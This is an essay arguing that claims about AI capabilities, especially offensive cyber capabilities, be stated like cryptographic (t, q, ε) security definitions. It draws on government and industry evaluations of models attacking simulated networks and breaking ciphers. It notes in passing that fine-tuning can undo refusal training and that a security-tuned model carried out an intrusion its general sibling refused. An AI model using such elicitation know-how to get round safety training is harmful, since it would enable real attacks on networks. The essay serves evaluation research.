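# Cryptographic security definitions as a model for AI capability claims

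## What the phrase "the model can" leaves unsaid

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can do, such as "the model can break into a corporate network". Companies make these claims when they release a model, and government testers make them after examining one. Developers also base decisions on these claims. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the large developers' safety plans work. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for some danger and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer takes a precaution, such as not releasing the model.

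The word "can" is vague. The sentence about the corporate network is true whether the model gets in once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time. The break-in could cost ten dollars or ten thousand. The people giving the instructions could be novices or a team of experts, and they could be using the model as its developer sells it or a copy they have trained further for the purpose. Cryptographers had much the same problem with the word "secure". They responded by writing the attacker's limits into the definition, and capability claims might take the same form.

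### What happens in an attempt

The example is close to a real result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026 on a model from Anthropic. The institute built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The testers had told it to attack and had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained access to the network, which strictly speaking does not cover gaining that access.

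A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. Its core is a mathematical function that takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, usually with some randomness, which is one reason the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The function then runs again with the new token added. Every token takes computation, so testers often count tokens to measure inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. The attempts on the simulated network used up to 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed that attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have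 reported that the models cannot complete it.

A function that produces tokens cannot access a network by itself. It needs a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that passes the model's output to tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back as new input. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple one that they and others at Anthropic used to look for unknown flaws in software. It puts the software being tested and its source code in an isolated environment and gives the model a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security flaw. The model then reads code, runs the software and tests possible flaws until it reports one or stops without finding any. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model rated most promising, and a last copy checks whether each report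 is real and worth attention.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. It is usually short compared with the original training. It can improve a skill or undo earlier training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or repeated attempts. The person or program that does this is the elicitor. Barnett and Thiergart include adequate elicitation among the assumptions that a developer should state and justify, because evaluators who elicit poorly may wrongly believe that a system can't do a task. They argue that to rule out misuse, evaluators may need more access than the public gets, such as permission to fine-tune the model and a version without its safety training.

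### Eight things left open

The claim "the model can break into a corporate network" leaves open at least the model version, the tasks, the spending, the number of attempts, the access and help it had, the success rate and the date, each of which can change whether the claim is true.

The phrase "the model can" leaves out which version of the model was tested. After its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later state of the model under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network, up from 3, and in 3 of 10 on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. With so few attempts, the first difference could easily be luck. The second result changed the answer to whether "Mythos Preview" can complete Cooling Tower.

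"Cooling Tower" is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. But the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation, so its failure was hardly evidence about industrial systems. The same checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Whether it seems to be a reliable hacker therefore depends on whether one cites the puzzles or the 32-step attack.

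A capability claim should report spending and the number of attempts together. Using the scaffold described above, Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Both figures are correct, but, as they point out, the lower one makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a better measure from Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks. The measure is cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's own attempts in that work, at up to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average. If a model's $10 attempts succeed once in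 a thousand times, its cost per success is $10,000, and a claim that it "can" do the task could refer to either price.

Access can mean access to the target or access to the model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) covers both. The consultancy had 18 models attack a live, defended company network, once with a stolen employee login and once without. Claude Mythos took full control of the network under both conditions, and three other models did so only with the login. Access to the model mattered too, because OpenAI's general model refused a task that involved stealthy intrusion, while a related model tuned for security work carried it out. What a person can do with OpenAI's models therefore depends on which of the two they can use.

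In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of the 18 models when each had only a bare machine, scoring 13 against the leader's 80. Paired with a software attack harness, it rivalled the leader. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, which gives the firm an interest in alarming its readers. But the finding also undermines the firm's own ranking, so it is harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

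Results also depend on how people are involved. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial at the research institute RAND with 157 participants, some novices and some technically trained. Half had AI tools. On the easiest of three attack sequences, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, though the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences, with or without AI. The trial ended in January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) describes a later test that gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a scaffold that lets a model run commands by itself, using models available in April. The prompts contained no meaningful security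 knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The later study used different models and an agent instead of a chatbot, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. But it does show how quickly the claim "novices cannot do this with AI" went out of date. Progress has not slowed since. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on multi-stage attack scenarios, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The date of a claim matters even if the model never changes, because somebody may find a better way to use it next year.

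The last omission is the success rate, which testers sometimes do state. One AISI result, paraphrased, is that in the institute's test set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the test collection. This fills most of the gaps but leaves open how far another elicitor could get. The institute acknowledges that its low token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do.

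### When does a model have an ability?

Philosophers have argued for a century about what it means for a person to be able to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt one of the philosophers' answers to language models. They start from the view, which they think most practitioners already hold, that a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Background conditions are the model's setup in a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the procedure for picking tokens. An advantage of this view is that failing on a bad prompt doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, just as an expert on Ming vases is still an expert in a badly lit room.

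A model can reliably give the right answer by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model reliably gives the right answer without adding the two numbers.

To deal with such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. On their analysis, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X on the test questions where the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at doing X. For short, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries", without supposing that it has a will. Their test for trying is that the output should change when, and only when, the question changes in a way that matters to X. If 24 replaces 23, a model that is adding will give a new answer, while the model told to say 57 will not. An evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and asks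 whether, under some set of conditions, the remaining ones are reliably correct.

The analysis explains refusals by separating what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its capability depends on the best performance that someone with given resources can get out of it, while its tendency depends on how often it behaves that way in ordinary use. Training a model to decline requests for hate speech mostly changes how often it tries to write it, not how well it does when it tries. A model that nearly always refuses to attack a network may still be quite able to.

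Harding and Sharadin acknowledge an awkward case. If training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to do X, it would seem natural to say the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Their possible repair is to require that the model has a practically available action, meaning one it is reasonably likely to take, that would lead to it doing X.

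This closes two of the eight gaps and part of a third. Harding and Sharadin fix the version by identifying a model with its parameters and architecture, so a fine-tuned copy counts as a different model. They fix the tasks by requiring an evaluator to settle first how to generate test questions and what counts as success. They partly cover access by allowing a narrower claim about what a model inside a product can do as deployed, where the evaluator varies only what a user could vary, often just the prompt. A model behind a flawless content filter would keep its general ability but lack the narrower one.

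Harding and Sharadin attach no number to "reliably". They say the threshold depends on the capability, since with something like hate speech a single bad situation may be cause for concern. They leave what *users* can do with a model to separate work. Most important here, the words "there is some set of background conditions" put no limit on the effort needed to find those conditions, so a prompt that took a minute to write counts the same as one that took a year of automated search to find.

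A model might succeed on only 1% of independent attempts at a task where a program can check success. A scaffold that runs the model 300 times and returns an attempt that passed the check would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the scaffold counts as a background condition, the model is reliable at the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an especially complex scaffold makes a new model, but they draw no exact line, and a loop with a checker is not complex.

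Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder still. In their procedure, the evaluator tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the model lacks the ability if there is none in which it reliably succeeds. If "none" means none of those tried, the conclusion depends partly on how many the evaluator tried. If it means none at all, no finite amount of testing can establish it. They also remark that the computing budget needed to elicit a capability by fine-tuning could serve as a measure of how hard it is to elicit. This suggests a possible solution, which is to replace "there is some way" with "there is some way within this computing budget".

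### The proposal

An attacker with unlimited time can break most encryption by trying every key, so "nobody can break it" would be false of nearly every scheme in use. Cryptographers instead say that no attacker with a specified kind of access, and at most a given amount of computing time and number of queries, succeeds with more than a stated probability.

The proposal is to state AI capabilities in the form of a cryptographic security definition, with the elicitor in the attacker's place. A positive claim would say that a known method, within stated limits, makes a given model succeed at a given task with at least a certain probability. A negative claim would say that no method within those limits does better than a certain probability. This wording is fairly easy to apply to AI, but comparable evidence may be harder to get, because cryptographers can often prove a claim about every attacker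 from a stated assumption, whereas people who test AI models mostly have a record of what they tried.

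## How cryptography defines security against a bounded adversary

Before 1982, cryptographers trusted a scheme mostly because clever people had tried to break it and failed. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their lecture notes, Bellare and Rogaway describe how somebody would propose a scheme and others would look for an attack. If they found one, the designer repaired the scheme and the search began again. Nobody could tell when the process was finished, so a company with a product to sell eventually had to ship it and hope the scheme was secure. Bellare and Rogaway remark that it is hard to base a science on knowing that Don Coppersmith, a renowned codebreaker, thought about a scheme and couldn't find an attack.

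In the 1940s, Claude Shannon defined perfect security, which an encryption scheme has if any two messages are equally likely to produce a given encrypted text. Even unlimited computing time doesn't help an adversary break such a scheme, but the key has to be at least as long as everything it encrypts, which is impractical for most uses. Modern cryptographers therefore accept schemes that an adversary could break in principle, as long as breaking them would take more computing than anybody has. For example, Bellare and Rogaway describe a guarantee that an adversary using at most t computing cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most t/2²⁰⁰. The guarantee covers every adversary within that limit, whatever method it uses.

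The definitions behind such statements began with *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), by Goldwasser and Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley. They were working on public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can read it. The schemes of the time were designed to make it hard to recover a whole message, but they might still leak part of it. Goldwasser and Micali compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends will still recognise the person, and strangers can still see the person's height and hair colour.

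Goldwasser and Micali wanted an encryption scheme that leaks nothing about a message, so they had to define what leaking nothing means. If a yes-or-no property of the message holds with probability p, where p is at least one half, someone who always guesses "yes" is right with probability p. They said that an adversary has an "ε advantage" if, after seeing the encrypted message, it guesses correctly with probability greater than p + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number. A scheme is ε-secure if no adversary has an ε advantage for any property that is easy to compute. They then built a scheme and proved that it meets this definition, assuming that an old problem in number theory is hard.

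### One definition, step by step

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) works through the example of pseudorandom generators, which comes from Blum and Micali and from Yao. Computers need random bits, for instance to make keys. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The definition has to make "look random" precise.

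Rogaway first defines the syntax of a generator, meaning the kind of object it is. A generator is a function G that takes a string of n bits, called the seed, and returns a longer string of N bits. The syntax sets no standard of quality, so a function that ignores its 100-bit seed and always returns 200 zeros is still a generator, though a terrible one. Rogaway advises always keeping an object's syntax separate from the measure of how good it is.

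To measure quality, he sets up a game for an algorithm D, called the distinguisher, which plays the part of the adversary. D has access to an oracle, which one can picture as a button. Every time D presses it, D receives a string of N bits, without seeing how the oracle produced it. There are two versions of the game:

- In game 1, the oracle picks a fresh random seed s at each press and returns G(s).
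- In game 0, the oracle returns N random bits at each press.

D doesn't know which game it is in. It can press the button several times and compute whatever it likes from the strings. Finally it outputs a single bit, 1 if its guess is game 1 and 0 if its guess is game 0. Its advantage against G is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0],

where Pr stands for probability, taken over the random choices of both the oracle and D.

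The subtraction removes credit for guessing. A distinguisher that always outputs 1 is right every time it plays game 1, but it also outputs 1 every time it plays game 0, so its advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. One that flips a coin gets ½ − ½ = 0. An advantage of 0.9 means D tells the games apart very well, and an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ means it can barely tell them apart.

The generator that returns 200 zeros does badly on this measure. D presses the button once and outputs 1 if the string is all zeros and 0 otherwise. In game 1, it always outputs 1. In game 0, it outputs 1 only if 200 random bits are all zero, which has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Its advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, or practically 1, and it needs almost no computing to achieve this.

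Other security games have much the same parts. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists a set-up phase, the adversary's queries, a winning condition and a bound on the probability of winning. It uses the term "challenger" for the party that runs the scheme honestly and answers the queries.

### Limits on the adversary

So far the definition measures the advantage of one distinguisher against one generator. No generator can keep the advantage small for every distinguisher. Suppose that the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200. A distinguisher can press the button once, compute G for all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and output 1 if any result matches the string it received. In game 1 there is always a match, but in game 0 there is hardly ever one, because G can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. This distinguisher's advantage is therefore at least 1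 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for every such G. The definition needs a limit on how much computation the distinguisher may use, and cryptographers set that limit in two ways.

The older definition is asymptotic. It uses the seed length n, which the user can increase, as the security parameter. A generator is secure if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has negligible advantage as n grows. Polynomial time means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

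The advantage must be this small because an adversary can try again. Albrecht points out in *Definitions!*, a university lecture based on Rogaway's paper, that the probability of at least one success in m attempts is at most m times the probability of success in one attempt. If m is polynomial and the probability for one attempt is negligible, the adversary's overall chance of success is still negligible.

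An asymptotic definition classifies a scheme as either secure or insecure, which is convenient for proving theorems. But it implies nothing about any particular value of the security parameter n. A scheme might be secure in the limit and still be easy to break at the key length people use. The definition also applies only to schemes defined for every n, and many real ones come in only one or a few sizes.

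Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000) introduced concrete security, the alternative to the asymptotic approach, in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*, a version of which they first presented in 1994. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) applied it to encryption in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, which first appeared in 1997. They compare the asymptotic approach to asking only whether a problem has a polynomial-time solution, when most research on algorithms is about how fast the solution can be.

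Concrete security definitions express the adversary's resources as numbers, mainly its running time t and the number of queries q that it makes to the oracle. An advantage function then gives, for any t and q, the largest advantage that any adversary within those limits can achieve. Nobody has to specify a strategy, because the maximum is over all of them.

Bellare, Desai and colleagues count an adversary's queries separately from its running time, t, even though every query takes time, because the two are hard to get for different reasons. An adversary can compute on its own machines for as long as it can pay for them, but to see a message encrypted under somebody else's key, it usually needs that person's system to do the encrypting. Their convention includes in t both the time the oracle takes to answer and the length of the adversary's own program, so storing a huge table of prepared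 answers in the program increases t.

A scheme is **(t, q, ε)-secure** if every adversary that runs for at most t steps and makes at most q queries has an advantage of at most ε.

In Albrecht's example, which leaves out q, every adversary that runs for 2⁶⁴ steps against a generator with a 128-bit seed might have an advantage below 2⁻⁶⁴. For scale, the roughly 190 billion ARM chips made by 2020 would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations if they all ran at 2 gigahertz for a century.

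A single triple of numbers gives only one point on a scheme's advantage function, and one needs the whole function to know how secure the scheme is. An adversary that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ in 2⁶⁴ steps can often repeat its attack 2⁶⁴ times, and so succeed fairly reliably in 2¹²⁸ steps. But Albrecht notes that one can't reason in the other direction. Even if certain success takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a fast attack might work a third of the time. And if one step gives a success probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸, two steps might still give a very high probability. AI tasks can have such jumps too, as the token threshold on AISI's 32-step attack showed.

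The concrete definition doesn't specify which values of t, q and ε are good enough, and Rogaway says openly that the approach avoids this question. Because it never defines a "reasonable" adversary or an "insignificant" advantage, it can't define when a scheme is secure. On this view, the advantage is already a measure of security, and turning it into a verdict is often unnecessary and even artificial. The person who uses the scheme has to decide whether it is secure enough. Bellare and Rogaway say in *Pseudorandom Functions*, another chapter of their notes, that security depends on the resources the attacker invests.

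Rogaway doesn't think the choice between asymptotic and concrete definitions changes the basic idea, which is to measure how well a distinguisher can tell two things apart. An asymptotic proof usually contains a concrete bound that an experienced reader can extract. But he thinks the choice shaped the field, because asymptotic language put practitioners off and widened the gap between them and the theorists.

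The concrete style suits capability claims better. An AI model is one fixed object, with no security parameter that goes to infinity, and a government or a company wants to know what somebody could do with it for a thousand dollars or a million. But a concrete claim doesn't give a yes-or-no answer. A developer deciding whether to release a model would get a set of numbers and still have to decide which are acceptable.

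### Choosing the right game

Precise limits on the adversary don't help if the security definition uses the wrong game, and the obvious game is often wrong. Block ciphers, from which much of practical encryption is built, are an example. A block cipher takes a key and a block of n bits and returns another block of n bits. For each key it is a permutation, meaning no two inputs give the same output, so somebody with the key can reverse it. The old American standard DES works on 64-bit blocks, and its successor AES on 128-bit blocks.

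A cipher can be insecure even if nobody can find its key from examples of its inputs and outputs. Bellare and Rogaway show this with a cipher that returns every block unchanged. Its outputs reveal the entire input but nothing about the key. Even an adversary with unlimited time and queries can only guess the key, and for a key of k bits the guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

The next definition Albrecht considers, that the adversary must not learn the input, is too weak. A cipher that encrypts only the first half of each block would satisfy it, because the adversary could read the second half but would not learn the whole input.

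Cryptographers settled on a game that resembles the one for generators. In game 1, the oracle encrypts whatever blocks the adversary sends, under a random secret key. In game 0, it answers with a permutation chosen at random from all the permutations of n-bit blocks. The adversary has to tell which game it is in. Against the do-nothing cipher, it can send a block of zeros and check whether zeros come back, which gives it an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ with one query. Bellare and Rogaway also prove that an adversary that is good at finding keys can do well in this game, so a cipher that resists adversaries in this game also protects its key.

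This game lets the adversary have any block it chooses encrypted, which few real attackers can do. Rogaway argues that the definition was never meant to describe a real attacker, and that it is useful because a simple, pessimistic definition is easier to build on. But his defence also relies partly on the fact that AES seems to meet the definition.

Assuming an overly strong adversary may have greater drawbacks in AI than in cryptography. If a model still fails when the elicitor has more than any real attacker would have, such as fine-tuning access, the inability claim is stronger. But with a capable model, giving the elicitor this advantage may leave no inability claim that holds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would is likely too conservative and a poor use of effort.

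Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect forgeries. For years people assumed that it needed no definition of its own, because separate definitions of secrecy and authenticity already existed. Cryptographers wrote one around 2000. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency published an authenticated encryption scheme, and Rogaway recounts that he broke it in less than a day, as did another group working separately. He credits the definition, which made it clear what an attack would have to achieve. This is only an anecdote, from someone who has spent his career on definitions, but it is a plausible account of how a clear target helps people search for attacks.

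Rogaway also openly discusses flaws in his own work. He and Bellare had defined security for protocols that give two computers a shared secret key. The cryptographer Charles Rackoff then showed that a protocol could satisfy their definition and still be unsafe for some uses of the key, because the definition required the adversary's test of the key to be its last move. Rogaway expects most first attempts at a complicated definition to contain a similar flaw, and there is no reason to expect first attempts at defining AI tasks to do better.

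### A bound with numbers in it

A standard result about block ciphers shows the difference that actual numbers make. Proofs about encryption methods are often simpler if they treat the cipher as a random function, which picks each output independently. A random function can give the same output for two different inputs, which is called a collision, but a permutation never does. An adversary can therefore try to tell the two apart by sending q different blocks and looking for a repeated output.

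The chance of a collision is easy to bound. The first answer can't repeat anything. The second matches the first with probability 1/2ⁿ, the third matches one of the first two with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, and so on up to the last, which matches an earlier answer with probability at most (q − 1)/2ⁿ. Adding these up gives

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (q − 1))/2ⁿ = q(q − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹,

which is about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ for large q. Bellare and Rogaway prove that no adversary making q queries can tell a random function from a random permutation with a larger advantage than this. The bound doesn't contain t at all, so extra computing time is useless here and only queries count. It is also close to the best possible, because the adversary that just looks for repeats gets an advantage of at least 0.3·q(q − 1)/2ⁿ until q becomes very large.

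Now suppose that an adversary sees 2³² blocks, which is about four billion.

| Block length | Bound after 2³² queries |
|---|---|
| 64 bits, as in DES | 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵ = ½ |
| 128 bits, as in AES | 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁶⁵ |

At 64 bits each, 2³² blocks come to about 34 gigabytes, which a busy server might send in an afternoon. The chance of a collision at that point is about 39%, slightly less than the bound because the bound counts overlapping cases more than once. For the same number of 128-bit blocks, the chance is less than one in 36 billion billion. The adversary would need 2⁶⁴ of these larger blocks, or about 300 billion gigabytes, to raise the bound to one half.

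An asymptotic analysis would miss this, because for any polynomial number of queries, q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ becomes negligible as n grows, whatever its value at block lengths of 64 and 128. The concrete bound distinguishes a 64-bit block cipher, whose security guarantee is weak after 34 gigabytes, from a 128-bit one, whose guarantee is still strong at that volume.

It also shows why Rogaway leaves users to judge whether a bound is good enough. Even with 64-bit blocks, someone who changes keys after every 2²⁰ blocks, or about 8 megabytes, faces a bound of 2⁻²⁵ per key, about one in 34 million, and might reasonably keep the old cipher. Someone using the same cipher to back up a large disk under a single key should not keep it, because the same formula gives a much larger bound.

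Most statements about real ciphers also rely on an unproved assumption. For AES as a stand-in for a random function, Bellare and Rogaway give a bound with two terms. The first is the collision term, which grows with the square of the number of queries, q. The second is a small constant times the number of keys the adversary has time to try, divided by 2¹²⁸. The second term assumes that no attack is much better than trying keys, which Bellare and Rogaway stress is a conjecture. Cryptographers can connect many schemes to a few such conjectures through reductions, which prove that breaking a scheme would also mean breaking the component it relies on. The evidence for the conjectures themselves is that people have looked for attacks and not found them.

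### The elicitor as adversary

Rogaway ends his paper by guessing that definitions could do for other parts of computer science what they did for cryptography, though he admits he has no particular evidence. He also thinks a definition can be worth having without any theorems, because it helps people say what they mean. Theorems about AI capabilities are scarce, so the more modest hope is that definitions will make claims about those capabilities clearer.

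In the analogy to AI capability claims, the elicitor is the adversary, the model is an oracle that the elicitor may query, and the task is the game.

| Cryptography | Capability claims |
|---|---|
| Adversary | Elicitor |
| Oracle | AI model |
| Game and winning condition | Task and scoring rule |
| Challenger | The evaluator's test set-up |
| Running time t | Computing by the elicitor and the model |
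| Number of queries q | Calls to the model |
| Advantage | Success above a stated baseline |

The positive claim proposed earlier, which we will call a bounded capability claim, describes a successful adversary, in this case an elicitor, like the distinguisher that exposes the generator of zeros. Anyone with the same access can check the claim by running the elicitor again. The negative claim, a bounded inability claim, has the form of a (t, q, ε)-security claim. Finding one elicitor within limits t and q that wins with probability above ε disproves it, however many earlier elicitors failed.

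AI researchers don't usually define capability this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal definition, on which a model has a capability if its average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. This definition includes no budget, and it takes an average where a security definition takes a maximum. If one prompt in a hundred makes a model succeed every time and the others never work, the average success rate is 1%, but an elicitor who finds the right prompt succeeds every time. The average is a sensible measure of how the model will do for ordinary users, but it could badly mislead somebody worried about a determined attacker, who needs only one prompt that works.

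Google DeepMind's paper is closer to the cryptographers' view. It describes elicitation as finding the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. This leaves no clear point at which to stop, because there is always some further way to improve the score. Cryptographers face the same problem with the distinguisher that tries every seed, so they state the advantage as a function of the adversary's resources instead of looking for a natural stopping point. Evaluators could likewise report success at several levels of resources and let readers pick the one that matches the attacker they fear. These results would only be a lower estimate, though, because an advantage function is a maximum over all adversaries and an evaluator has tried only a handful.

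Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, have already applied security games to a related problem, defining when an AI system is safe from attack. They treat the system as an "AIOracle" with two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that answers prompts. They use a list of on/off settings to specify what the adversary may do, such as seeing the model's internals or inserting text into its training data or prompts. They use one game to check that the system works when it is not under attack and another to check that it withstands attacks.

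The adversary in Villa and colleagues' definition wins by making the system fail to be helpful or harmless, whereas an elicitor wins by getting a task done. Both cases need a rule for deciding who has won. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define whether an answer from a general-purpose system is correct or useful, so they assume a test that returns true or false. Capability claims face the same problem for tasks such as giving good advice on a laboratory procedure. The problem is much smaller for tasks in a simulated network, where a program can check whether the model took control.

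Success at cryptanalysis, the breaking of cryptographic schemes, is unusually easy to check. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 191 tasks, each built on a real cryptographic scheme. The agent reads the scheme's source code and writes an attack program. The program then plays a formal security game against a controller that holds the secrets and answers only the permitted queries. If the program wins, the testers rerun it with fresh random values to confirm the result, so no human or AI judge has to grade it.

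Testing whether an AI model can break a cryptographic scheme involves two games, one inside the other. In the inner game, the AI agent is the adversary attacking the scheme. In the outer game, the researchers are the elicitor, the model is the oracle, and the task is to win the inner game. A claim that a model can break a scheme belongs to the outer game, so it should state the researchers' budget as well as the attack's. Fluri and colleagues make this possible by plotting results against running time, cost and tokens. Claude Mythos 5 performed considerably better than the other four models once it had enough of these resources.

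SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme with a 128-bit key. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found a way to recover the entire key from the same two queries, using a design flaw that, as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported. The attack refutes any claim that SpoC resists adversaries who can make at least two queries and have a modest amount of computing time. Anyone can run it to verify the corresponding claim that the models can break SpoC.

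On 49 schemes with known practical attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 42 times and GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models, 32 times. When a model failed, it had typically found the right kind of weakness or even the intended attack, then used up its budget trying to turn it into working code. These failures are evidence that the model can't break the scheme within the budget the researchers set, but they are little evidence that it would fail with a larger one.

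## Counting compute during an attempt and before it

A claim that no adversary "running for at most t steps" succeeds means little unless the reader knows what counts as a step and when the counting starts. Cryptographers have disagreed about both, and the same questions arise when an evaluator reports that a model failed at a task within ten million tokens.

### What cryptographers count

The simplest attack on a cipher is exhaustive key search. The adversary obtains a block and its encrypted form, then tries keys until one encrypts the block to that form. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ equally likely values, so t trials find it with probability t/2ᵏ.

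The DES cipher has 56-bit keys, so there are about 72 million billion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to search them. According to EFF, the machine used an ordinary PC to control a large array of custom chips, which together tried 88 billion keys a second. It took less than a year to build, cost less than $250,000, and won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. At that speed, it had about a one in four chance of finding the key within 56 hours, and trying every key would have taken nine and a half days. US officials had maintained that decrypting a single DES message would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars. This was a bounded inability claim, with limits on money and time, and EFF disproved it with a machine that stayed well within those limits.

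Each trial involves a whole encryption, so the number of trials understates the work. *CryptAttackTester* (2023) presents software for checking how much computation attacks need, measured in operations on single bits. By its count, searching for a 128-bit AES key takes a median of under 2¹⁴¹·⁸⁹ bit operations. A median search tries half the keys, or 2¹²⁷, so this is about 30,000 bit operations per key.

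Attacks also need memory, and some have steps that must run in sequence, so they take a long time however many machines the adversary owns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to account for all of these requirements when it asked for new public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. As NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* explains, nobody could predict how fast or expensive such computers would be, or what new attacks people would find for them. NIST therefore set up five categories instead of asking for a precise strength, and defined each by comparison with a well-understood attack.

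| Category | Breaking the scheme must cost at least about as much as | NIST's estimate in classical gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a 128-bit AES key | 2¹⁴³ |
| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function | 2¹⁴⁶ |
| 3 | Finding a 192-bit AES key | 2²⁰⁷ |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash function | 2²¹⁰ |
| 5 | Finding a 256-bit AES key | 2²⁷² |

A gate here is one elementary logical operation. A scheme qualifies only if it meets the standard on every measure of computing resources that NIST considers relevant in practice.

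For quantum attacks, NIST suggested a separate limit, MAXDEPTH, on how many operations may follow one another. Grover's algorithm, the best-known quantum method of key search, needs only about 2⁶⁴ repetitions to search 2¹²⁸ keys, but they have to run in sequence. Dividing the keys among four quantum computers only halves the time each one needs, so the total work doubles. A faster attack therefore takes more computation in total, which NIST estimated for AES-128 at 2¹⁷⁰/MAXDEPTH quantum gates. The attack needs 2¹³⁰ gates at a depth of 2⁴⁰, about what NIST expected a quantum computer to get through in a year, and 2¹⁰⁶ at a depth of 2⁶⁴.

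People still dispute which measure to use. Bernstein (2023), in *NIST's criteria for attack-cost metrics*, wrote that NIST appeared to have stopped requiring one candidate, Kyber-512, to match AES-128 in classical gates. NIST was relying instead on what it called "realistic models of computation". So whether a scheme belongs in category 1 can depend on the measure.

### Attacks that nobody could afford to prepare

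The standard definition of concrete security counts the compute used to run an attack but not the compute used to find it. The definition therefore covers every algorithm within the compute limit, including those that nobody could ever find. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, worked out how much difference this makes.

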